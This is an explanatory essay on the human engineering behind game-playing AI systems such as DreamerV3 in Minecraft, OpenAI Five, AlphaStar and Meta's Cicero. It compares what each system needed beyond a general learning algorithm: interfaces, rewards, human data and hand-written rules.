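Dreamer's shared settings also changed between versions. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), a study that reused the 2023 values, lists a memory of one million steps and separate learning rates for the world model and the actor. Hafner and colleagues later moved to five million steps, one learning rate and a different optimiser. They also report that they tried other ways to control exploration but found no settings that were stable across domains. So people did tune Dreamer, but they tuned it for all the tasks together, and a new user can use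 these settings without repeating the work.

Dreamer also gives reason to doubt MuZero's central choice not to train its hidden state to reproduce the observation. Dreamer does train its hidden state this way, and removing the training signal from reconstruction hurt performance more than removing the signals from rewards and values. Learning to reconstruct the screen may be wasteful for one game, but it provides a training signal in any game, even before the player has scored a point.

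### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is the best test of Dreamer's fixed settings, because each training run took about nine days and the team could not do much tuning. The game takes place in a randomly generated world made of blocks. To obtain a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and dig deep underground, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Dreamer used its default settings and no human examples, and all ten training runs found at least one diamond. An earlier system, VPT, had needed recordings of human play and 720 GPUs for nine days, while Dreamer used one GPU for the same length of time.

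By the end of training, it obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) attributes this low rate to possible weaknesses in the world model's long-term memory and proposes replacing that part of the model with a transformer.

The learning algorithm needed no adaptation to Minecraft, but the team changed the game a lot to suit it, as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* describes in detail. They reduced the mouse and keyboard controls to 25 actions, some of which craft a whole item in one step. They held the jump key down for 200 milliseconds because the game sometimes missed a shorter press. They fixed an error that ended the episode when the player broke the diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond. Besides the picture, the player receives counts of more than 400 kinds of item and a record of which milestones it has reached. It gets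 a reward of +1 for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, a scheme the team took from an earlier competition.

The most important change was to the time it takes to break a block. In the normal game a player holds the mouse button down for several seconds, which is hundreds of steps. A beginner choosing at random among 25 actions would pick the right one 400 times in a row with probability

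$$\left(\tfrac{1}{25}\right)^{400} \approx 10^{-560}$$

and so would never discover that blocks can break. The team followed earlier researchers in making blocks break within a few steps. They argue that holding a button down isn't what makes Minecraft interesting, which is reasonable. But someone had to notice the problem, decide that it didn't matter and change the game, and no part of Dreamer could have done so.

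A 2025 successor, Dreamer 4, learns purely from recorded data, without practising in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that it is the first system to obtain diamonds this way. The method can therefore be used where practice is expensive or dangerous, but it brings back the need for recordings of the task, which AlphaGo Zero had eliminated for Go.

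### One network for many games

With MuZero or DreamerV3, the same method trains a separate player for each game. Other researchers have studied whether one network, with one set of weights, can play many games, and whether what it learns in one game helps in another.

DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Zolna and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), is the best-known attempt. It is a transformer that learned to imitate recordings of 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Most of the game recordings came from other AI players that had each learned a single task. As *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* points out, Gato could not improve on its own, so for every game it needed recordings from a player that was already good at it.

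Training Gato on so many other tasks seems to have hurt its performance at Atari. It reached the human average in 23 games, while a network of the same kind trained only on Atari did so in 44. Reed and colleagues thought a larger network might close the gap. They also kept one Atari game, Boxing, out of the training data to see whether training on other tasks would help Gato learn it, and found no benefit. They suggested that Boxing looked too different from everything in the training data.

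Lee, Nachum and colleagues at Google had more success in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) by staying within Atari. They trained one transformer on recordings of simpler systems learning to play 41 games. Unlike Gato, which copies its examples, this network also learned to predict how well a stretch of play would turn out, so the team could make it favour moves associated with high scores. It reached about 126% of the human level on the team's overall measure, somewhat better than the play in the recordings. Given a small amount of data from each of five new games, it learned them better than networks that started from nothing. Experience of other games did help, though the new games came from the same console and used the same controls.

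MuZero's median of 2,041% is far higher, but sharing a network may not account for the whole gap, because MuZero trained by playing each game for billions of frames, while the shared network learned only from recordings of weaker players. To measure the effect of sharing, one would have to train shared and separate networks on the same experience with the same total computing power. Gato's Atari comparison comes closest to this, and the separate network did better in it.

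## What did OpenAI Five and AlphaStar need beyond a general learning algorithm?

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. It learned the game with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that contains nothing specific to Dota. OpenAI still spent more than two years on the project, mostly on parts of the system other than the algorithm. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of StarCraft II later that year, also needed nearly a million recorded human games.

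In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own spells, and most of the map is hidden. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game, more than a hundred times the number of moves in a game of Go.

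PPO alternates between playing and learning. As the network plays, it predicts how much reward will follow. If an action turns out better than predicted, by an amount $A_t$, training makes that action more likely, and if it turns out worse, less likely. PPO limits how far one round of training can go by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

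where $r_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its probability during play. OpenAI set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so a successful action with a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12.

After the victory, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had expected to need more sophisticated ideas, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which plans on several time scales. It found that it needed scale instead, and achieving that scale was "the bulk of our research effort". Irpan (2018), writing from outside OpenAI in *dota 2 five*, was also surprised, because he had thought plain PPO would fail at such long games. He guessed that the main obstacle to a professional match would be the software engineering needed to lift the restrictions on the game, more than the training time.

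### What the network saw, did and earned

OpenAI chose Dota 2 partly for its programming interface. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), an interview about an earlier one-against-one version of the bot, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman recalls going down a list of the most popular games. League of Legends was at the top, but it didn't run on Linux and had no programming interface. Dota 2 ran on Linux and had an interface, and its maker, Valve, happened to release one for bots just as the project began.

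OpenAI's team wrote code that gives OpenAI Five the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers instead of screen images. These cover the position and health of up to 189 units, each hero's items and spells, and countdowns to events that good players track in their heads. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they did this because they wanted to study strategy instead of vision, and because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed. But the network then received only the information that somebody had thought to include. The 2017 bot couldn't detect that an opponent was teleporting away, which any human sees on screen, because nobody had yet added that input.

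OpenAI Five's network picks a primary action, such as moving or casting a spell, and then up to three details: a target unit, a point on a 9 × 9 grid, and which of the next four frames to act on. With at most 30 primary actions, this gives 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. Many are meaningless at any given moment, and hand-written filters remove primary actions the hero can't currently use. Against the world champions, a hero had on average between 8,000 and 80,000 actions available. Knowledge of Dota also shaped the network, which has a separate output for choosing teleport targets because teleports are so rare that a shared output learned to aim only the ordinary spells.

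Designing the reward also required knowledge of the game. A win earns 5 points, a hero loses 1 point for dying and gains 0.006 for each unit of gold, and the team earns between 2.25 and 4.5 points for each enemy tower it destroys. The developers chose these values at the start from their own experience of Dota and changed them little afterwards. Because heroes grow more powerful and collect far more rewards late in a game, every reward except the one for winning is multiplied by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, so after half an hour the same event earns about 22% of its original value.

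Another adjustment divides rewards among teammates. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

where $\tau$ is the "team spirit". Suppose that one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. With $\tau$ at 0.3, the hero keeps 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06. With $\tau$ at 1, all five get 0.2. The team started low, so that each hero could learn which of its own actions paid off, and raised $\tau$ as the players improved.

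Berner and colleagues tested how much the detailed reward mattered by training a small version of OpenAI Five on wins and losses alone. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The small version learned more slowly without the detailed reward but still reached 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-coded bot. The version that beat the world champions scored 254. The test was too small to show whether a full-sized run could have reached that level without the detailed reward.

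Hand-written rules made some decisions instead of the network. They bought the items, chose which spell to improve at each level, decided which items to keep at hand and steered the courier that delivers purchases. During training, these rules varied the purchases at random, partly according to what people buy, which was the only use of human game data. A separate program picked the heroes before each match. It looked up the network's estimated chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible line-ups and assumed that the opponents would make their best choices.

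OpenAI also restricted the game to 17 of the 117 heroes and removed items that let one player control several units. When it spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the system's play with the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and was improving too slowly to be ready for the match. OpenAI had not worked out why. A small test suggested that adding heroes would mostly just require more training, since using 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%, but the longer attempt is better evidence about professional play.

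### Training while the game kept changing

OpenAI built a training system called Rapid to run PPO at this scale. Between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores ran the games, 500 to 1,440 GPUs chose the actions, and another 480 to 1,536 GPUs updated the network. Fresh data was surprisingly important. At first each machine played a whole game before sending its results. By then the network had gone through thousands of updates, and the old data often did harm. The final system sent data after every 34 seconds of play. In small experiments, a delay of a few minutes slowed learning badly, and using each piece of data two or three times could double the training time.

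The team kept adding inputs, actions and items, and Valve kept changing the rules. Normally, engineers would start training again after such changes, because the old network no longer fits the new inputs. OpenAI instead used a set of techniques it called "surgery" to carry the trained network across. If $E$ is the code that turns a game state $s$ into inputs and $\pi$ is the network, the new versions $\hat{E}$ and $\hat{\pi}$ should satisfy

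$$\hat{\pi}(\hat{E}(s)) = \pi(E(s)) \quad \text{for every } s$$

so that the player behaves exactly as before until training resumes. Suppose that the first layer computes $y = Wx$ from the inputs $x$, and an engineer adds some new inputs $x'$, such as timers. Surgery fills the new weights with zeros:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x' \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

The network ignores the timers at first, and training then moves their weights away from zero if they prove useful.

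Other changes needed more care. In August 2018 the team doubled the size of the network's LSTM, the layer that carries information from one step to the next. Setting the new units' starting weights to zero would have left the units identical, so the engineers used random values just small enough not to hurt play. They also gave the network control of "buyback", with which a dead hero pays gold to return at once. The network used buyback worse than the old script had, and the rest of its strategy began adapting to games in which every player misused it. The team reverted the change, then reintroduced it in a growing share of games. Surgery could not remove inputs, so some obsolete ones stayed until the end of training.

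OpenAI Five went through more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months, about one every two weeks. The team made one of these changes only eight days before the match with the champions, when it moved to a new version of Dota 2. People also adjusted the training settings, not always well. In August 2018, in the days before The International, the game's yearly championship, they repeatedly changed the learning rate, hoping for a late jump in skill, but OpenAI Five lost both of its games there.

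### The champions, the public and Rerun

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning champions, by two games to none. OG's Johan Sundstein told The Register (2019) that he thought his team had the first game "for sure", and that the second, which lasted 21 minutes, was rough. By then, training had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. This figure includes only the computing used to update the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost of the run.

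OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 games that the human side abandoned as wins, but without them the rate is still 99.0%. Under its restricted rules, OpenAI Five was therefore superhuman by a reasonable standard, although a few teams found ways to beat it.

After the match, the team ran an experiment that separates the resources used to develop the system from those needed to train it. In May 2019 they started a new network, called Rerun, from random weights. It used the final version of the game, the final inputs, actions and architecture, and a simpler schedule that changed only four training settings. It needed no surgery. After two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The team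 stopped training then, although Rerun was still improving.

Rerun used about a fifth of the computing power of the original run and produced a stronger player, so most of the original computing went into training unfinished designs. Berner and colleagues say they could not have run Rerun first, because they learned what to build during the ten months of the original run. Surgery saved them time during that process. They roughly estimate that training from scratch for two months after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months. But surgery probably also limited how strong the original network became, since it levelled off below Rerun's strength.

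The difference of about 620 petaflop/s-days probably understates the effort that went into development, because it leaves out small experiments, false starts and staff time. Rerun also kept the scripts, the reward and the restricted hero pool, so it measures how much compute a team needs to retrain a finished design for the same game. A new game would require repeating much of the development.

The larger network, better inputs and settled training schedule must have contributed a good deal to the improvement in OpenAI's system after The International. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times more training computation, which implies that the version that lost had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun needed only 50% more than that to surpass the version that beat the champions.

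Even the finished design was not entirely reliable. During work on Rerun, including an item called Divine Rapier made the players get worse, while a repeat without it kept improving. The rapier is valuable and drops when its owner dies, so the opposing team can pick it up. OpenAI suspects that this made rewards too erratic to predict. The original run had avoided the problem, perhaps because OpenAI happened to add the rapier after raising team spirit to 1.

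### What AlphaStar took from human players

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies. Each player uses one of three races, which have different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2019). Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again, so there are about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step.

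Learning from scratch fails in StarCraft because many good strategies look bad at first. A player that has learned to fight with ground troops gets weaker when it first builds aircraft, because it can't yet use them well, and trial and error leads it back to ground troops. DeepMind therefore began by training one network per race to imitate human play in 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, then refined the networks on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Imitation alone produced a player better than 84% of ranked humans.

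Human games continued to guide AlphaStar during reinforcement learning. It was penalised for departing from the imitation network's choices, and in some games it also earned a bonus for following a strategy taken from a human game. The team summarised each strategy by the first 20 buildings and units and by everything the player had built. Choosing that summary took knowledge of StarCraft.

In small-scale tests on one map with one race, the team rated several uses of human data on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "Elite" bot scores 603:

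| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| With human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. In the StarCraft tests, learning without human data made almost no progress, but the tests were much shorter than AlphaStar's full training, so they don't prove that human data is necessary.

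### The league

Ordinary self-play also has a weakness in StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. A player that trains only against its latest self can cycle through the same strategies and forget how to beat old ones. DeepMind instead trained a league of players. Three "main agents", one per race, tried to beat everyone. Three "main exploiters" searched only for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" searched for strategies that nobody in the league could counter. DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of all twelve as future opponents, and by the end the league held almost 900 players.

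Main agents spend about half of their games against the frozen players, and they meet the most difficult ones most often. If agent $A$ beats opponent $B$ with probability $P_{AB}$, it meets $B$ with probability

$$\frac{(1-P_{AB})^p}{\sum_C (1-P_{AC})^p}$$

where the sum covers all candidates $C$ and $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Take $p = 2$ and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

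In the small-scale tests, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Without exploiters, agents trained only by self-play rated 1,519, almost as high as agents trained against the team's mixture of opponents (1,540). But the self-play agents were worse at beating their earlier versions. They won an average of 46% of games against the earlier version they did worst against, compared with about 70% for agents trained on the mixture. A rating against a fixed set of opponents would not have shown most of that difference.

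AlphaStar's network combines a transformer that processes the list of units, convolutional layers for the map and an LSTM for memory. It chooses the parts of an action one after another, each depending on the ones before. During training, the part of the system that predicts the winner also received information about the opponent's side of the game, which raised the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 22% to 82%. This gave AlphaStar no unfair advantage against people, because it doesn't use that part when it plays them.

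AlphaStar's full league used 32 TPUs for each of 12 agents over 44 days, or about 16,900 TPU-days. Each agent had 16,000 games running at once.

### Arguments about a fair interface

In December 2018, an early AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Wünsch did not play his usual race. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* quotes DeepMind's claim that the Komincz match took place "under professional match conditions". Many viewers objected that AlphaStar won by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a person could. Korzekwa thinks they were mostly right, though he found the comparison harder than it looks (*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, 2019).

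The early version of AlphaStar could also see all visible parts of the map at once, while people see one screenful at a time. Vinyals, who co-led the project, said in an online question-and-answer session that this was mostly to save computation, because games take two to three times as many actions when the player has to move a camera. A prototype that used a camera then played a further game against Komincz and lost.

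Speed matters more in StarCraft than in Dota because a StarCraft player can use every extra action to control another part of an army, while a Dota player controls only one hero (Irpan, 2017, *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*). For the final AlphaStar, DeepMind worked out new limits with professional players and Blizzard, the game's maker. AlphaStar had to move a camera to see details, could take at most 22 different actions in five seconds, and acted about 110 milliseconds after each observation. It also decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise.

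AlphaStar still had some advantages over people. It could select units anywhere on the map and target places outside the camera view more precisely than a person, and its inputs listed facts that people have to remember or infer. Wünsch judged the result "very fair", but he had advised the team and is an author of the paper. The camera did make the game harder, lowering the imitation network's win rate against the Elite bot from 96% to 87%. Allowing more actions per minute didn't help in the team's tests, possibly because the agent then spent its training on perfecting small fights.

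Vinyals and colleagues criticise OpenAI Five for its simplified rules, its scripts and its unrestricted view. Berner and colleagues reply in part that reaction time is the main measure of dexterity in Dota, and that OpenAI Five's averaged 217 milliseconds, close to a typical human value of 250. They also believe that seeing everything at once gave OpenAI Five no significant advantage, but they offer no test of this. AlphaStar played worse when limited to a camera view, which is a reason to doubt their claim, although the two games make different demands on attention.

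### Why Grandmaster is not superhuman

The final AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's public matchmaking system. Its ratings with the game's three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, which placed it in the Grandmaster league and above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) called it the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without game restrictions.

About 90,000 people were ranked on the European server, so some 180 players could still have ranked higher than AlphaStar, which placed above 99.8% of them. Wünsch was one of those better players, with a rating of 6,334 over his latest 200 matches. The final version of AlphaStar also played only 30 games per race, on the four maps it had trained on that were still in use, against opponents who mostly didn't know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't measure how well AlphaStar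 would do against people who could study it over many games. OpenAI Five passed a harder test in that respect, though in a smaller version of its game.

### Staff, and what another game could reuse

The OpenAI Five paper has 25 authors and credits 14 of them with developing and training the five-player system. The AlphaStar paper has 42, of whom 31 designed and built AlphaStar. These counts are a poor measure of labour, because someone who worked for a month counts the same as someone who worked for three years, and the people at Valve and Blizzard who built the interfaces are left out. The Y Combinator interview is more informative about how people spent their time. Szymon Sidor, one of about ten people who built the 2017 bot, said that there was almost no day-to-day machine-learning science, perhaps a few person-weeks, and that the rest was engineering.

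Sidor also said that a colleague had spent three months writing a Dota bot by hand, and that a learned bot then beat it after a week or two of work. This comparison slightly understates the work behind the learned bot, since others had spent those months connecting the game to the training software. But it supports Brockman's view that machine learning multiplies what programmers can do. When a professional beat the 2017 bot by buying an item early, the team added that purchase to the bot's practice games, and the bot learned how to respond through training.

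The table sorts the parts of both systems by whether another game could use them.

| Kind | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | For another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings | 16,000 values about units, items and spells | Up to 512 units, a map and player statistics | New list of facts |
| Interface | Valve's bot interface | Blizzard's interface, with camera and speed limits | New connection and new limits |
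| Architecture | LSTM with inputs and outputs shaped for Dota | Transformer, map layers, LSTM, step-by-step actions | Mostly reusable |
| Data | Self-play, item statistics from human games | Human games, then the league | League reusable; recordings new |
| Reward | 21 rewarded or penalised events | Result, plus bonuses for human strategies | Only the result carries over |
| Infrastructure | Rapid and surgery | Training system and league coordinator | Mostly reusable |
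| Hand-written rules | Purchases, spell upgrades, courier, hero choice | Summary of human strategies | New |

OpenAI reused Rapid to train a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers, but the project still needed its own simulator and sensors. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) attributes the success to large-scale distributed training, a policy with memory, heavy randomisation of the simulator and a choice of sensors that the simulator could model.

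Vinyals and colleagues argue that AlphaStar's learning algorithm, league and network components would suit many other domains, but they tested them only on StarCraft. Berner and colleagues likewise suggest that their methods could solve any two-team game with strictly opposed interests that can run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Meeting that condition also takes work. Before any network could start to learn Dota 2, Brockman had to package the 17-gigabyte game for a storage system that accepted pieces of at most five gigabytes, automate the installation of Valve's frequent updates, and write the link between the game and OpenAI's software.

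## What did Cicero need for a game played by negotiation?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. Whoever holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. They don't have to keep their promises. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. Equal forces block each other, so a player usually needs help from another player's units to advance. In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, the first AI system to play the full game at a human level.

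Self-play, which was enough for AlphaZero, works badly in Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that when two players have strictly opposed interests, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. When players also gain by cooperating, it may settle on conventions that only copies of the same program follow. An earlier self-play system was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy without talking, but did poorly in games with several people because it didn't behave as human allies expected. Language makes the problem worse because programs that learn to communicate by talking only to each other tend to develop messages that people can't read.

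### From plan to message

Cicero's dialogue model learned from human conversations. Meta licensed an archive of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with a total of 12.9 million messages. The team took a 2.7-billion-parameter language model already trained on internet text and trained it further to predict the next message in these games. Its input lists the conversation so far, every unit's position, recent orders and the sender's skill on a scale of 1 to 5. During play the team always set the skill to 5 so that the model imitated good players. Expert players also wrote sample opening messages for it to follow, because its own first messages varied in quality (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

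A second model decides whether to write to a given player. The archive didn't record when turns began and ended, so this model often scheduled messages after the deadline, and the team ended up using it only to decide whether to write. It also sent too few messages compared with the best players, who write about 2.5 times as many as the average, so the team added rules that made Cicero start more conversations.

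A model that imitates people will propose whatever a typical player might. To make it argue for Cicero's own plan, the team conditioned every message on an "intent", a set of orders for the sender and the recipient in the game's shorthand. For example, "NTH S BEL - HOL" means that the fleet in the North Sea supports the unit in Belgium as it moves to Holland. In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays England, and France has explained that it needs its fleet in the Atlantic. The intent is for England to move from London to the North Sea and France from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic. The dialogue model turns this into "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

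To learn this, the model needed an intent for every message, but the archive didn't include any. The orders players gave were a poor substitute, because people lie and change their minds. The team therefore trained another model to predict orders from a conversation and applied it to each message as if the conversation had ended there. They left out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, judging by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn. They also inserted fake messages in which both players confirmed their orders. On 194 messages the team labelled by hand, these steps and a better starting model raised the share of correct predictions from 77% to 97%.

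The intents for the current turn come from a planner, which uses an algorithm named piKL to predict other players' orders by assuming that each player $i$ maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score when $i$ follows the policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, $\tau_i$ is what a model of human play expects $i$ to do given the board and the conversation, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from that, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Cicero then chooses the orders that score best against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that match what it has said. The estimates of $u_i$ come from self-play with a similar penalty for departing from human play, much as in AlphaStar.

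Even with the board and the intent as input, the dialogue model made many mistakes. Two expert players on the team rated its messages in 126 situations and found that 13% contradicted the state of the game. Filters therefore check each message before Cicero sends it. The main filter consists of 16 classifiers trained to tell real messages from faulty ones. The team generated many faulty messages automatically by swapping place names, deleting earlier messages so that a reply no longer made sense, or having a weaker model fill in missing words. One classifier looks for errors in counting units and another for mistakes with words like "can't". Experts labelled about 3,300 messages from 21 games to tune and test the classifiers. In live games, the main filter rejected 53% of the dialogue model's messages.

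Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned orders look less likely, which removed 19% of messages in live games. When the wording could noticeably change the expected score, Cicero wrote eight candidates and discarded the three that seemed worst for it, for instance by giving away an attack. The team also blocked about 100 phrases by hand, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because players on the site often chat about such things and the model would have made up an answer.

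### The team and its predecessors

Of the paper's 26 authors, 19 worked on algorithms, code and experiments, three supplied Diplomacy expertise and labelled data, two helped collect data, and two managed the team. Their work combined language modelling, game theory and reinforcement learning. Co-author Noam Brown started on the project in 2019 and expected it to take a decade, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*.

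Cicero took only three years partly because its team could build on earlier Diplomacy programs. The first ones, from the 1980s onward, used handwritten reasoning and negotiated in fixed codes. DipNet, which *DipLLM* (2025) describes as the first Diplomacy player to use deep learning, imitated moves from about 150,000 human games. It played only "no-press" Diplomacy, the version without talking. Several later systems, some by members of the Cicero team, improved on it and reached expert level. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that Cicero's strategy module works much like these systems, with conversation as an extra input.

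Cicero's team extended piKL to cover players who coordinate in secret and found a way to label millions of messages with intents. A commenter under *Meta AI announces Cicero* doubted that the paper introduced any new techniques, which is too harsh given these two contributions.

### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between August and October 2022. It was a blitz league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn and a fixed end after eight game years. If nobody has won by then, a player with $n_i$ supply centres scores

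$$\text{score}_i = \frac{n_i^2}{\sum_j n_j^2}$$

so seven players who finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres have squares that add up to 238, and the leader gets 100/238, or 42%. Cicero's average was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% of its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

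Cicero played like a strong human, but its results don't show superhuman play. One regular player ranked above it, the league was open to players of all levels, and 40 games is a small sample for a game with so much luck in who allies with whom. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* contrasts this with Go, where even the world champion would now lose every game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's Diplomacy research among examples of superhuman performance against top professionals, but Cicero's results don't support that claim.

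The conditions probably helped Cicero as well. Its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI. In an earlier no-press experiment, some players said they had tried to identify the program to attack it, and any player can lose badly if all six opponents agree to attack them. Bakhtin and colleagues also suspect that time pressure kept people from noticing Cicero's mistakes, and they expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder.

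### Marcus and Davis on hand-built structure

Within days of the announcement, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis analysed Cicero in Communications of the ACM. They were impressed and saw it as evidence against the view that one general learning algorithm with little built-in structure can do everything. Before any training began, people had divided Cicero into specialised modules. They also built much of its data by hand and supplied symbolic representations such as the order notation. Marcus and Davis conclude that machine learning may be most valuable inside highly structured systems like this.

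Marcus and Davis also say that Cicero's structure makes it hard to adapt. Adapting AlphaZero to a 20 × 20 Go board would take very little new human work, but adapting Cicero to a different map would require people to play another 125,000 games on it first. They guess that even modified rules would mean retraining almost from scratch, and they doubt that much of the architecture would carry over to another task, such as negotiating a work schedule.

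They are right about the trained models and the data, which are all specific to Diplomacy. The planning algorithm, piKL, is more general. Brown and colleagues report that it also predicts strong human players' moves better than plain imitation does in chess, Go and the cooperative card game Hanabi.

But Cicero's structure may reflect the limits of 2022 language models more than how such systems should be built. The classifiers for counting and negation exist because the dialogue model couldn't reliably count or handle "can't". The blocked phrases also compensate for the model's weaknesses. The intents partly do too, since with them the model didn't have to learn which moves were legal or sensible. On this reading, a better language model would make much of the engineering unnecessary.

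The planner is harder to explain this way, because it supplied playing strength. In simulated games, Cicero averaged 32% against six "imitation agents", which chose their orders and intents by copying people. One imitation agent averaged 4.5% against six copies of Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) also attribute Cicero's success mainly to strategy and much less to communication. Talking did have some effect. Cicero's final orders included more effective support between players than the orders it had planned before any conversation, but less than pairs of human players managed.

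### General language models play Diplomacy

If Cicero needed its structure because language models were weak, newer models should be able to play without it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets language models play the full game without any Diplomacy training. A harness is the software that gives a model its observations and a way to act. The table compares this harness with Cicero.

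| Job | Cicero | Harness of Duffy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the game | Human archive, then self-play | Instructions in the prompt |
| Describing the board | Text for the dialogue model, a numerical encoding for the planner | Text with legal moves, nearest enemies and shortest paths |
| Choosing orders | Planner | Language model |
| Deciding whom to write to | Trained scheduler and rules | Language model, in fixed rounds |
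| Keeping messages in line with orders | Intents and a filter | Left to the language model |
| Handling errors | Classifiers and blocked phrases | A retry, then a default such as holding |

Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Games ran until 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. The score adds the year in which the player was last alive, its supply centres, and a bonus for winning early:

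$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + \mathbf{1}_{\text{winner}}\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

Judging by the published scores, years count from 1900, so surviving to 1925 with ten centres earns 35. OpenAI's o3 did best with an average of 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, averaged 31.1, and Gemma 3, with 12 billion, averaged 29.4. Gemma's score is equivalent to surviving to 1925 with about four centres, one more than France has at the start.

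The models could therefore play complete games, negotiate and often expand without an archive, a planner or classifiers. Duffy and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning emerges from large-scale language modelling without specialised training, but their results support this only for play against a weak opponent. The game engine rejected 6–14% of orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer mistakes.

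The harness also contains engineering specific to Diplomacy. Someone had to decide to list each unit's nearest enemies and the paths to them. The smaller models also wasted many turns by ordering units to hold, so the team rewrote the prompts to push them to attack. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 59% to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the new prompts and three out of ten with the old ones. Ten games is a small sample, but the difference is large, and the new prompts came from people who had watched the models play and understood what was going wrong. Writing prompts is still far less work than what Meta did for Cicero.

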